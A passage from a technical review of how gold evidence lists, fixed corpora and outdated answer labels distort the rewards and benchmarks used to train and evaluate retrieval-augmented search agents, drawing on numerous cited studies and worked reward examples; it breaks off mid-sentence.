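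| Search method | Quality score | Searches with no listed document | Share of those that contain the answer | Number of such searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest question | 0.18 | 72% | 28% | 173 |
| With conversation | 0.44 | 35% | 45% | 135 |
| Expanded questions | 0.55 | 23% | 68% | 133 |
| Expanded, plus neural search | 0.59 | 18% | 72% | about 114 |

The last column helps explain the one before it. The number of false negatives fell somewhat as search improved, but real failures, in which the documents lacked the answer, fell much faster, from 375 with the weakest method to around 13 with the strongest. (In the remaining cases the documents supported only part of the answer.) So when a search returns no listed documents, a weak search engine has usually failed, while a strong one has usually found the answer in documents outside the list.

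This change in proportions is only part of the explanation, because the list also became worse at telling sufficient results from insufficient ones. Kochergin and Konovalov took the share of insufficient results that the shortcut correctly flagged and subtracted the share of sufficient results that it wrongly flagged. This difference, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one, fell from 0.52 to 0.15.

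Several checks suggest that little of the effect comes from phi-4 being too generous towards documents on the right topic. When given documents from unrelated conversations, phi-4 rated only 4.1% of them sufficient, and correcting for that lowers the 72% to about 70%. A second judge and a separate model that labelled 250 cases with the search method hidden were both stricter, but they found the same trend. Some cases need no judge because the search returned a nearly word-for-word copy of a listed document. This happened in 16.4% of the supposedly failed searches with the third search method, compared with 1.6% for the weakest method.

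The most practical check was to have a model answer the questions from the disputed documents. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 62% to 67% correctly when phi-4 had judged the unlisted documents sufficient, 23% to 30% when phi-4 had judged them insufficient, and 1% when it had no documents. The model was instructed to decline without documents, so the 1% is little evidence of what it remembered. But the gap between the first two results is hard to explain if phi-4 was just accepting documents too readily.

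In 41% of the false negatives with the third search method, the missing evidence was in a document that the collection's builders had gathered as a distractor for the same question. In another 19% it was in a document listed for a different question in the same conversation, in 14% in a near-duplicate of a listed document, and in 13% in another part of a listed page. The distractors in BrowseComp-Plus also come from searches about the question, so some of them may contain valid evidence too.

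RECOR's distractors might be unusually bad, so Kochergin and Konovalov repeated the analysis on MTRAG, a collection of conversations in which human annotators marked passages and nobody gathered distractors. The share of supposedly failed searches that contained the answer again rose with better search, from 23% to about 40%. Unlike most gold lists, MTRAG also records which passages the annotators saw and rejected. Of 109 false negatives for the neural search method, 56 rested only on passages the annotators had never seen for that question, and just one rested only on passages they had rejected. The annotators' judgments were mostly sound, but they had not seen many of the passages.

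This suggests that a reward based on a fixed list could become less accurate as a search agent trains. Early on, an agent that misses the listed pages has probably found nothing useful. Later, when its queries are better, it may well have found the fact on another page. This is an extrapolation, since Kochergin and Konovalov compared search methods and did not train an agent, but the arithmetic behind the rising error rate would be the same.

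### Other routes and other answers

In multi-step questions, a different reading of one step can lead to a different answer. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, recorded for more than one label. The reference answer is Warner Music Group, the parent of Warner Bros. Records, but an agent that picks Columbia Records as the label will answer Sony Music Entertainment.

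Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, estimated how common such questions are, using 49,938 training questions from three collections. They took five existing search agents and had each attempt every question 16 times, which produced nearly 4 million attempts. They then narrowed these down:

1. A language model removed attempts whose answer meant the same as the reference answer. If an agent never found the reference answer in its 16 attempts, all its attempts at that question went too, on the grounds that the agent probably couldn't handle it. After the removal of identical answers, 208,829 attempts remained.
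2. Four other language models read each remaining attempt and judged whether the pages it had retrieved supported its answer. An attempt survived if at least three of the four said that they did, and 19,529 survived.
3. A language model grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "five" and "5".

By this method, 27.6% of MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions have at least one valid answer besides the reference. The share is 19.3% for Natural Questions, a collection of mostly single-step questions, and 7.2% for 2Wiki, another multi-step collection. A similar check on test questions gave 11.1% for HotpotQA.

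Two of the paper's own authors reviewed 100 of the accepted answers and agreed with 96%. Requiring two votes instead of three would have passed nearly twice as many attempts, but human agreement would have dropped to 79%. Some accepted alternatives differ only slightly from the reference answer. For one question about where a person died, the reference answer is Constantinople and the alternative is a palace in Constantinople. On the other hand, the method can find only answers that one of the five agents reached from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and it discards the hardest questions. The 27.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate, though the quantity it estimates is loosely defined.

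The figure also excludes questions with a different route to the *same* answer, because the first step removed every attempt that reached the reference answer. For example, it would have removed an attempt in which the agent identified Shirley Temple through the film's sequel and answered "Chief of Protocol". Such routes are important for retrieval rewards and may be more common than alternative answers, but this study doesn't count them.

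Zhang, Niu and colleagues then changed the outcome reward. Their agent may give several answers, and the program compares them with an expanded answer key. The measure is again F1, this time calculated on answers instead of paragraphs. If at least one answer is right, then:

reward = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1)

A correctly formatted answer that matches nothing in the key earns a reward of 0.1. Suppose the key for the record-label question now contains both Warner and Sony. An agent that answers only "Sony Music Entertainment" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3 and its reward is about 0.87. The same answer would have earned 0.1 against the original key. An agent that gives both companies earns 1.

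Agents scored higher when trained with the expanded answer key than when trained on the same questions with the original single answers. On four multi-step test sets, the average score rose from 44.4 to 48.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 43.1 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

Part of that gain may come from hedging. The four test sets still have one reference answer per question, and the score gives partial credit to an agent that lists the right answer next to a wrong one. An agent that can't decide between two answers, one of them right, would average 0.5 by picking one at random and 0.67 by giving both. The agent trained on single answers did not have this option. AmbigQA is a fairer test because human annotators wrote down the alternative answers, so giving several is often correct. There the expanded key raised the score from 44.6 to 48.1 for the larger model and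 from 38.2 to 43.1 for the smaller one. The missing answers seem to have made training less effective, though how much less is uncertain.

### Whether incomplete labels still rank systems correctly

Researchers who use sparse labels can reasonably argue that a benchmark doesn't need to credit every valid document, as long as better systems still score higher. If the gaps in the list lower all systems' scores by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

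BrowseComp-Plus supports this defence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on its 830 questions with the same search engine. The agents' accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with their recall of the listed evidence. Six agents are few for a correlation, but the pattern also held within single questions, where agents that found the gold documents usually answered correctly and agents that missed them almost never did. If the collection were full of unlisted pages with the answer, the agents that missed the gold documents should have been right more often. However, the result is specific to a collection of only about 100,000 documents, chosen around these questions, which left out most of the web pages that might have served as alternatives.

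Arabzadeh and colleagues found that relabelling MS MARCO queries changed the ranking of search systems. For each of 500 queries, they gathered the labelled passage and the top passages from the stronger systems, then had workers compare them in pairs. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new label. They then scored 16 systems with the old and the new labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

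In their published scores, 21 of the 120 pairs of systems change order between the old labels and the new ones, and 19 of those are among the ten highest-ranked systems, which form only 45 pairs. The old labels separate strong systems from weak ones very well, but among the top ten they predict little better than chance which of two systems will score higher on the new ones. An imaginary system that always put the old labelled passage first would come 13th out of 17 under the new labels. These labels are also biased, because they could come only from passages that the stronger systems had ranked first or that already had a label, but this would not explain why those systems changed places with one another.

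Yuan and colleagues found a smaller effect on MMDocRAG. When they gave credit for copies of the listed evidence, 11% of the pairwise orderings among 65 competitive systems reversed. A 14-billion-parameter model that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned rose from 20th to 4th place, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th. One likely reason is that the gold list contains copies in 46% of the questions. The fine-tuned models in that family cited only 1.5 to 2 excerpts per question, and the original score counted each copy they left out as a miss.

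The defence therefore holds for coarse comparisons of finished systems and weakens for close ones. It does not extend to rewards, because a list that ranks every finished agent correctly could still train an agent to favour listed pages over valid unlisted ones. Suppose a list contains half of the valid pages for each question. Two finished agents would each lose about half of their credit, and the better one would stay ahead. An agent in training, however, changes its behaviour in response to the score. On the Temple question, it would make more queries that lead to W2 and fewer that lead to O2. Its recall can rise because it has moved from unlisted pages to listed ones, even if it finds no additional facts.

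In a paper that Arabzadeh and colleagues discuss, Craswell and colleagues, the creators of MS MARCO, raise the possibility that models trained on its sparse labels learn quirks of the labelling, so that their gains would vanish under a slightly different judging scheme. But they note that such models still perform well in an annual evaluation with pooled and much fuller labels. However, the system that led the MS MARCO leaderboard, which uses the sparse labels, ranked lower in that evaluation. Craswell and colleagues suggest that some of its competitors there may have trained on fuller labels from an earlier year. If so, each system did best on the kind of label it had trained on.

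## Evidence labels tied to Wikipedia or another fixed corpus

Most of the gold lists described so far point to documents in a fixed corpus, a frozen collection used in place of the web during training. Often it is a copy of Wikipedia from 2018 or 2019. The main advantage is lower cost. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SearchGym* that one pass through 30,000 training questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, takes about 720,000 searches and would cost over $500 with a commercial search service. A local copy of Wikipedia avoids these fees and doesn't change between training runs. But the labels cover only that collection, so a program can't use them to score a page from anywhere else.

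### Titles and passage numbers

In the Temple question, the label for W2 could be the article's title, "Shirley Temple". The State Department's page O2 is titled "Shirley Jane Temple Black", and the Christian Science Monitor's article has "Shirley Temple Black" in its title. All three pages mention her time as chief of protocol, but a program that matches titles exactly would credit only W2. If it accepted any page with her name in the title, it would also credit the other two, and every page about her films. A title shows who a page is about, but not whether the page contains a particular fact.

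Passage numbers are even less portable. Software splits the corpus into short passages and numbers them, so a number identifies a passage only within one copy of Wikipedia split in one way. If the same software processes a newer copy, the old number for the passage on Temple's appointment might point to a passage about somebody else. Titles usually survive such an update, but a matching title would earn credit even if an editor had since moved her diplomatic career to a separate article.

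### Missing documents and ignored documents

Suppose the reward is the answer score plus 0.25 × coverage, and the corpus doesn't contain W2. No attempt can cover the second fact, so the best possible score drops from 1.25 to 1.125. This doesn't favour any attempt, because the cap applies to all of them and GRPO compares attempts at a question only with one another. But training still rewards guessing, because an attempt that happens to give "Chief of Protocol" from memory scores a full point more than one that doesn't, although neither could look it up.

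The opposite mismatch, where the corpus contains both W2 and O2 but the list has only W2, is the one that lowers the O2 attempt's score by 0.125 points and pushes the agent towards W2.

Both mismatches can affect the same question. If the corpus contains O2 but not W2, an attempt that reads W1 and finds the answer in O2 scores 1.125, and so does an attempt that reads W1 and guesses the answer. Knowing that W2 is missing and that the answer was correct isn't enough to tell these attempts apart, so a researcher has to look at what the agent retrieved.

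### What the 2018 Wikipedia corpus leaves out

The 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in much of this research lacks many documents labelled as evidence. Zhao and colleagues searched it for all the documents that HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2Wiki list as evidence for their training and validation questions, and 295,331 were missing. Of the 9,000 questions on which they trained their own agents, 3,321 (37%) had gold evidence that the agent could not retrieve.

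Such questions affect training when some attempts succeed and others fail. The agent trained with a plain outcome reward solved 1,697 of them at least once in eight attempts. It got 831 of them right every time, and these had no effect on training, like the questions it never solved. The other 866, almost 10% of the training set, had both right and wrong answers, so the update favoured whatever the successful attempts had happened to do. Three other training methods had between 698 and 890 questions with mixed results.

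Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents to the corpus and retrained all four methods. The table gives the average percentage of exactly matching answers on five test sets. All the agents used the repaired corpus in testing, so only their training differed.

| Training method | Trained on original corpus | Trained on repaired corpus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 43.69 | 49.49 | 5.80 |
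| GiGPO | 44.11 | 47.23 | 3.12 |
| IGPO | 43.70 | 49.12 | 5.42 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.63 | 2.06 |

The last three methods give credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares actions taken in similar situations across different attempts. IGPO rewards a search for making the correct answer more probable. Tree-GRPO starts several continuations from the same point and compares how they end.

The missing documents also matter during testing. When the highest-scoring agent in the table searched the original corpus instead, its average score fell from 49.49 to 39.89. Most of the loss came from 2Wiki, where its score dropped from 70.55 to 45.95. Its HotpotQA score fell by about 7 points.

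To check that the missing documents were responsible for the training gains, Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 affected questions and retrained on each corpus. The difference between the two corpora shrank to about 1 point or less for every method. Their figures also imply that agents trained on the original corpus improved by at least 1.4 points with each method when these questions were removed, even though that took away more than a third of the training data. A gain of that size could be noise, since Han and colleagues saw a standard deviation of 1.7 when they repeated their own training, but all four methods improved.

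### Memory or unlisted passages

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the correct answers to the 3,321 questions came largely from the model's memory. They call the questions unanswerable with the original corpus, but they checked only the labelled documents. An agent could have found the same fact in another Wikipedia article, just as the article on the stage play can replace W1 in the Temple question. Zhao and colleagues do not report checking the passages that the successful attempts retrieved, so they have not ruled this out.

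Their other results give their explanation some indirect support. All four methods reward answers without using a gold list, so an agent that found the answer in an unlisted passage would have earned full credit for a good search. If agents had answered most of the 866 mixed questions this way, removing those questions should have made the agents worse. Some HotpotQA questions are also easy to guess because they offer two choices, and eight random guesses would almost always include the right one. Memory and luck probably explain many of the 1,697 questions, but the share that unlisted passages explain is unknown.

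*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp-Plus after deleting all the listed evidence documents from its search index, leaving only the distractors. The models answered the questions with this search tool and, separately, with no tools. The experiment measured pass@4, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of four attempts.

The six models averaged 26.1% when answering from memory without tools and 6.2% with the depleted search tool, and all six scored lower with the tool. MiniMax M2.5, for example, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that a fruitless search leads models away from correct answers they would otherwise have given.

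This interpretation depends on the labels being complete, because the paper assumes that nothing left in the index supports the answers. Some distractors may well contain valid evidence, and a few of the remaining correct answers may rest on it. But the low scores limit how common this can be. If the distractors often contained everything needed to answer a question, six capable models should have scored more than 6.2%.

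The scores are much weaker evidence about pages that support a single clue. A model can confirm one clue from an unlisted page and still fail to identify the answer, which would look the same in this experiment as finding nothing. A retrieval reward, however, would have given no credit for that page even though it was useful.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the memory explanation for the 1,697 questions. These models could answer about a quarter of the BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory, but they mostly failed to do so after unsuccessful searches. The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied may have behaved differently, because they faced easier questions and were trained with rewards for correct guesses. Reading the passages those agents retrieved would test the memory explanation more directly.

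### When recall and accuracy disagree

Zhao and colleagues compared rewards in five settings. The plain outcome reward won three of them by only 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points and lost the other two by 3.0 and 1.7 points. IGPO's scores varied the most, from 29.70 with a base model that had no instruction training to 49.12 with Qwen3-8B.

The corpus can also change how the methods rank. In the setting where the outcome reward came first with 49.49, the four methods' scores spanned almost 5 points. When the team used the original corpus for both training and testing, the scores spanned only about 1 point and the outcome reward came third. A developer using that corpus could easily have drawn a different conclusion about which reward works best.

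Zhao and colleagues also compared the agents' queries on 2,000 further questions with annotated evidence. The GiGPO agent had a recall of 49.58%, while the agent trained on outcomes alone had 37.23%. Yet their answers were almost equally accurate, at 63.50% and 63.98%. A reward based on recall would have scored the GiGPO agent much higher.

One reason may be that only 4.20% of the documents the outcome-trained agent retrieved had already turned up in an earlier search, compared with 10.48% for the GiGPO agent. The outcome-trained agent also searched slightly more often. It may also have answered more from memory or found more unlisted passages, neither of which would show up in its recall.

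### Moving questions to another corpus

One way to avoid a narrow set of labels is to make new ones for a larger corpus. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with ClimbMix, 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models. ClimbMix has about 5,500 times as many documents as BrowseComp-Plus, and nobody chose them with the benchmark questions in mind. The first release, in August 2026, included 57 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. The October release has 80, along with 204 from HotpotQA and 139 from two other benchmarks.

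The team calls the process projection. An AI agent breaks a question into single facts and searches ClimbMix for a document to support each one. The old gold documents serve only as hints about the intended reasoning, and all accepted evidence must come from ClimbMix. Other agents then check the evidence and look for rival answers, and one of the researchers reviews the result. If something is missing, an agent searches again or makes a limited change to the question.

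The team then builds the new list. An agent writes four to eight queries for each fact, and language models read the candidates that pass a filter and judge which facts they support. The team also adds copies and near-copies of accepted documents. This step is important in ClimbMix because 39.6% of its documents have at least one duplicate or near-duplicate, so a label that named a single document would often miss a page with nearly the same text.

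The new lists are far longer than the old ones. The 204 HotpotQA questions have 11,090 labels, an average of 54 documents per question, whereas the original procedure started from two paragraphs. The 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions average 143 documents each, compared with 6.1 in the original benchmark. About a tenth of the labelled documents only rule out a rival answer, and many of the others support just one step. Even so, judging by these counts, a two-document list could miss many valid alternatives when an agent searches a large part of the web.

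Even these lists are incomplete. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran three search agents on all 423 questions and found 41,312 cases in which an agent had retrieved a document that nobody had judged for that question. Judging them all would have been too much work, so the team used rules based on literal phrases to choose which to judge. For a fact about when an observatory opened, a rule might require the observatory's name, the year, and either "founded" or "established". Only 4,403 of the documents matched a rule, and the judges accepted 3,102 of these (70%). The 36,909 that matched no rule remain unjudged, including any valid ones worded differently.

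The accepted documents and their duplicates added 3,456 labels. About 86% of these came from documents that only one of the three agents had retrieved, so a fourth agent would probably find more valid documents missing from the list. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues warn that their labels favour the three agents they used.

Longer lists also tend to include more documents that support the same fact, which lowers recall for an agent that retrieves only one of them. On the HotpotQA questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved only 17.2% of the labelled documents but found support for 90.2% of the facts. Measuring coverage of facts avoids this problem if any one of the labelled documents for a fact is enough.

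However, developers can't yet use these labels to train agents on coverage. The public release shows which documents are relevant to a question but not which facts they support. The team keeps that information private so that nobody can tune an agent to it, and presents the whole collection as a test set. The team suggests that others could project training questions in the same way.

Projection also loses most of the questions. Of the 830 in BrowseComp-Plus, 80 are in the October release, and the team changed the wording or the answer of 43 of those 80. Some of the lost questions presumably had clues that ClimbMix doesn't support. Others may have failed because the keyword search missed evidence that was there. The remaining questions are still useful for comparing search tools. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the first 57 this way, along with BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which has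 232 questions and about six million Wikipedia articles. A training set would need thousands of questions, though, and would have to start from a much larger pool.

### Training on a fixed corpus and searching the live web

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents trained on a fixed corpus don't work well on the web. They say that this kind of training relies on the assumption that the corpus contains all the necessary information, and that it doesn't expose the agent to the noise and variety of real websites. They trained their agent with live web search and report gains of up to 7.2 points over agents trained on fixed corpora.

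But their system differed in other ways, such as having a separate agent for reading web pages, so the 7.2 points can't be attributed to live training alone. Zheng and colleagues also describe a case in which their agent found the right answer with its first search and then kept looking to confirm it. A retrieval reward that penalises unlisted pages could discourage this kind of checking.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *ProMMSearchAgent*. They trained two versions of a model to answer questions about images, each for one pass through the data with the same settings. One version searched a 2025 copy of Wikipedia and the other searched Google. Across five test sets, the Wikipedia version averaged 48.83% and the Google version averaged 1.88 points more. Tool calls took about 13 times as long with Google. The Wikipedia version's text searches used only Wikipedia,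 but its image search returned stored results from Google.

Yan and colleagues also took 246 questions for which their agent had used text search and ran the same queries on Google and on Wikipedia. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with Wikipedia's. Some of the difference could come from pages outside Wikipedia, though Google may simply rank pages better.

Zhang, He and colleagues went further and trained their agent on about 3,600 invented pages about fictional people, places and organisations. This design prevents the first mismatch. They kept a link between two pages only if at least 5 of 15 test queries retrieved the target page, so the agent could find the evidence for every question. It could not answer from memory because the facts were made up. With live search, the 7-billion-parameter agent reached 42.7% on GAIA, a set of difficult research questions,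 and 49.0% on xbench-DeepSearch, a similar benchmark. A web-trained agent from another project, ASearcher, reached 38.8% and 32.0%.

The two agents also had different training questions and used their tools differently, so the invented pages don't necessarily explain the gap. A version of ASearcher trained on a local corpus scored 26.2% on GAIA and 43.0% on xbench-DeepSearch. Compared with that version, live training raised ASearcher's score by more than 12 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 11 on the other. The test used only 103 GAIA questions, so the 3.9-point lead of Zhang, He and colleagues there amounts to four questions.

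In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the 2018 Wikipedia corpus and tested them with Google. Their 7-billion-parameter agent scored 24.0% on GAIA after training on their generated questions and 15.6% after training on MuSiQue. This is good evidence that better training questions help even when the search tool changes. It doesn't show whether training with live search would have done better still, because all the trained agents in the comparison learned on Wikipedia.

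Taken together, these results weaken the claim that agents need live training. Yan and colleagues found only a small advantage for it in the one comparison that changed nothing else. But they don't test gold lists, because none of the four systems uses one:

| Study | What the agent searched in training | What the reward scored |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Live web | Word overlap with the reference answer, with a penalty for bad formatting |
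| Yan and colleagues | Wikipedia from 2025, plus stored image results | The answer, the decision whether to search, and formatting |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | About 3,600 invented pages | Word overlap with the reference answer |
| Xu and colleagues | Wikipedia from 2018 | The answer, as judged by a language model |

An agent trained on Wikipedia with an outcome reward might get used to the encyclopedia's style, but it gets the same reward whether it reaches an answer through a listed article or an unlisted one. So even if the agent does well on the web, training it with a gold list might have changed which sources it chose.

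Accuracy wouldn't reveal such a change. On the Temple question, an agent that always picks Wikipedia from Google's results gets the same score as one that reads the State Department's page and checks it against a newspaper. To detect the difference, researchers would need a record of which sites each agent opened and which other good pages it could have opened.

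## Labels that have gone out of date

An answer key and a gold list describe the world at the time they were written. This does little harm if the agent searches a corpus from about the same date. Problems start when the agent searches the live web or a newer copy of Wikipedia and developers still score it with the old labels. By then the answer may have changed, the gold page may have moved or lost the relevant text, or a newer page may have become the better source.

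### When the answer has changed

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, use California's minimum wage as an example. A plain search finds a 2021 article that gives the wage as $14 an hour. A search limited to recent pages finds an official page from 2025 that gives it as $16. (These figures illustrate the paper's method and are not a record of California's actual rates.)

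Suppose a training question written in 2021 asks for California's minimum wage without naming a year. Its reference answer is $14, and its gold list contains only the 2021 article. The table shows what three attempts would score in 2025 if the reward is exact match plus 0.25 × coverage:

| Label | Reads the 2025 page, answers $16 | Reads the 2021 article, answers $14 | Reads both, answers $16 |
|---|---|---|---|
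| $14 and the 2021 article | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| $16 and the 2021 article | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| $16 and the 2025 page | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

With the original label, the outcome reward and the retrieval reward both wrongly favour outdated information. If four of five attempts read only the current page and one reads only the old article, the training update favours the one with the outdated answer. Training also favours attempts that take the 2021 figure from pages not on the list, such as old news stories, Wikipedia snapshots and archived copies of the government page, because the outdated answer alone earns a full point.

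In the middle row, a developer has corrected the answer and forgotten to update the evidence list. The outcome reward is right again, but the agent scores highest when it also opens the outdated article.

The two rewards can also conflict. Suppose the gold list includes the government page's address, and the state has updated that page since 2021. An agent that reads the updated page and answers $16 earns 0.25 for finding the gold page and nothing for the answer, while an agent that reads the old article and answers $14 earns 1.00.

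### How many questions are affected

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, asked annotators whether the answers to existing questions depend on when or where the question is asked. They estimate that roughly 16.5% of questions in NQ-Open, a widely used version of Natural Questions, have such answers. They put the share of Natural Questions with time-dependent answers at around 15%. Annotators judged 41.6% of questions to be time-dependent when the answer came from a table, but only 11.1% when it came from ordinary text. For MS MARCO the figure was 13.6%. When Zhang and Choi collected the two latest answers to time-dependent questions, the earlier answer had often lasted about a year.

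Zhang, He and colleagues audited the questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA that Jin and colleagues used to train Search-R1. A language model flagged 12.75% of them as time-sensitive. In one reference answer, the University of Georgia has 13 championships in its athletic conference, but the correct number according to the audit is 16. In another, India's economy ranks seventh in the world instead of fourth. However, the model judged only whether an answer can change, so most of the flagged labels may still be correct. One of the example questions in its instructions, "Who was the producer of Today?", also doesn't specify which "Today" is meant.

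Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, did check whether answers had changed. They used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, searched the web for current answers in July 2025 and compared these with the reference answers. The last column below multiplies their two percentages:

| Collection | Questions | Time-sensitive | Of those, out of date | Out of date overall |
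|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | about 2.5% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | about 0.8% |

The true shares of out-of-date labels may be lower still. People who reviewed 105 of the search results found 89.52% of them accurate, and a wrong result would usually make a good label look out of date.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but lost credit because the label was old. This happened to GPT-4o-mini on 24.06% of the time-sensitive Natural Questions, though it matched the current answer on only 36.97% of them. If these figures are right, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered almost every question whose answer had changed but only about 17% of those whose answer had not. That is hard to believe, so some of these conflicts are probably differences in wording or mistakes by the model that compared the answers.

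Expired answers therefore probably affect a few percent of questions at most in these older collections. The rate can be much higher for facts that change often. *HoH* (2025) builds questions from pairs of old and new sentences in the same article and checks every month whether the answers have changed again. Its counts imply that 2.4% to 4.0% of existing questions needed a new answer each month.

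Zhang, He and colleagues blame bad labels, including outdated ones, for the collapse of Search-R1's training after about 160 steps. They base this on comparing its public training logs with their own run, which used different questions and an invented corpus. Search-R1 also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so its agent could have known about later changes only from memory. The comparison therefore can't show that outdated answers caused the collapse.

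### When the gold page has changed

If a page moves or disappears but the fact stays true, the outcome reward still works and only the retrieval reward goes wrong. How it goes wrong depends on how the program recognises a page:

- A program that matches web addresses gives no credit to a page that has moved. It also keeps crediting the old address after an editor has removed the fact from the page, which is a false positive.
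- A program that matches text may prefer an archive or a mirror site to the current page, because the copy still has the old wording.
- A program that matches positions in a file has the same weakness as one that matches passage numbers. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, identify each passage by its file and its start and end positions, so a sentence added near the top could change every label below it.

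An automatic check can't easily tell whether a gold page still exists. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested the links in reports written by AI models. Only 1 of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, compared with 19.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's. A link can fail because the page was deleted, the site blocked the visit, the connection was slow, or the model invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) looks for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, to tell deleted pages from invented ones. It doesn't count "access forbidden" responses as dead links because many sites, especially academic publishers, block automated visitors. In one of its experiments, 6.6% to 17.0% of all links returned this response, depending on the model. A developer who removed every gold page that returned an error could therefore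 delete many pages that people can still open.

Even when the address matches, the agent may have read an old version of the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) changed test pages between questions and found that OpenAI's search service gave an outdated answer to about 60% of follow-up questions, although it had just fetched the new version. The service probably answered from a stored copy and used the fetch to refresh that copy for the next question. A reward that checked only which page the service fetched would give full credit. Training on the live web can also involve older results. For example, Zheng and colleagues reuse stored search results when an agent repeats a query within a set period, such as seven days.

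### When a newer page is the better source

Kuissi and colleagues studied 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a software library for building applications with language models. They collected the documentation and code of ten related projects in October 2024 and again in October 2025, and had a language model judge which passages supported the facts needed for each answer.

In that year, LangChain's main collection shrank by 67%, and its share of the supporting passages fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. But 639 of the 640 required facts had support somewhere in the ten projects. For one question about an import error, the number of supporting passages rose from 12 to 26. LangChain had supplied almost all of the original 12, but the 26 came from six projects, and its competitor LlamaIndex supplied more than any other.

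An outcome reward still works when the evidence list is out of date, as long as the answer stays the same. A retrieval reward based on the 2024 list would give no credit for the new LlamaIndex passages but could still give full credit for an old copy of LangChain's documentation.

Kuissi and colleagues also found that 14 search models ranked almost the same in both years when measured by recall (Kendall's tau of 0.978), and less consistently when measured by coverage of the required facts (0.692). They made new labels for the second year, so this supports relabelling, not keeping the old list. The required facts came from the original questions and answers, so the study shows that the old answers still have support, not that they are still the best advice.

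### Dropping time-sensitive questions

The simplest repair is to remove questions whose answers can change. Before training on the live web, Zheng and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to filter out questions such as "Who is the current CEO of Apple?" This takes little effort and prevents many wrong rewards, but the agent gets little practice at recognising outdated pages. Filters also miss some questions. The best classifier Zhang and Choi tested failed to flag about 14% of the time-dependent ones.

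A narrower filter can keep recent facts. *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 test questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before its construction, but it leaves out questions whose answers may still change, such as a film's total box-office revenue. An agent has to find new information to answer the questions that remain. But a recent event with a settled result has no earlier answer that an agent could mistake for the current one, so these questions offer less practice at choosing between outdated and current answers. They also take a lot of work to check. Three people checked each question independently, and a fourth cross-checked their results.

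### Adding a date to the question

Specifying a date in a question, as in "What was California's minimum wage as of July 2021?", keeps its answer from changing. One question in GAIA does this by asking for the name of an architectural firm "as of June 2023". The review rules in *VeriWeb* (2025) go further and require questions to specify date boundaries and time zones where these matter.

Adding a date to the question makes the reward correct and makes archived pages good sources. But this trains the agent to find old facts, while someone who asks about the minimum wage without naming a year usually wants the current one. The developer also has to know when the label was true, and a collection's release date is only a rough guide because the annotator may have read a page that was already old.

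Adding dates to questions can lower a model's accuracy if it has not trained with them. Zhang and Choi added phrases such as "as of 2017" to questions for a system that searches Wikipedia. On questions whose answers don't change, its accuracy fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. Training with dated questions raised it to 39.8%, and accuracy on the whole test set rose from 19.4% to 23.0%. Current models probably handle dates better than this 2021 system did.

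### Refreshing the labels

Replacing old answers keeps the questions useful but can add new mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that about 800 of the Natural Questions items they examined were time-sensitive and that about 190 of those had outdated answers. If their search system replaced all 800 answers at the error rate found in the human review, about 84 of the new answers would be wrong. They recommend the system for studying old benchmarks, not for routine updates.

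Human checkers make fewer mistakes but cost more. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises regular manual checks of only 23 web addresses and 20 tasks. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) plans to add new questions once a year because fresh facts are scarce and the questions are expensive to generate. *PersonaTrail* (2026) automates part of the work by replaying recorded visits to websites. It keeps a task if at least three replays reach the original final page. Otherwise, a language model is given the target and checks whether the task is still possible. A replay can reach the right page even if the answer there has changed, so an outdated minimum wage could pass this test. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) relies less on fixed labels because its automated judge can assess answers that change over time.

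Updating the searchable pages does not by itself undo earlier training. Zhang and Choi took a system trained on old answers and switched its search from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to a 2021 copy. For questions whose answers had changed, the new answer appeared in the top 50 results 60.3% of the time, up from 35.4%. The system's accuracy on these questions rose only from 7.2% to 11.5%, and further training on newer answers raised it to 17.2%. The system was not trained by reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that a search agent trained on old answers can keep favouring them even after its search tool is updated.

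### Rewarding searches for recent pages

WebFilter, the system that Dai and colleagues built, trains an agent to use search operators. These are commands that limit a search to certain dates, websites or exact phrases. If the agent's output has the right format, its reward is:

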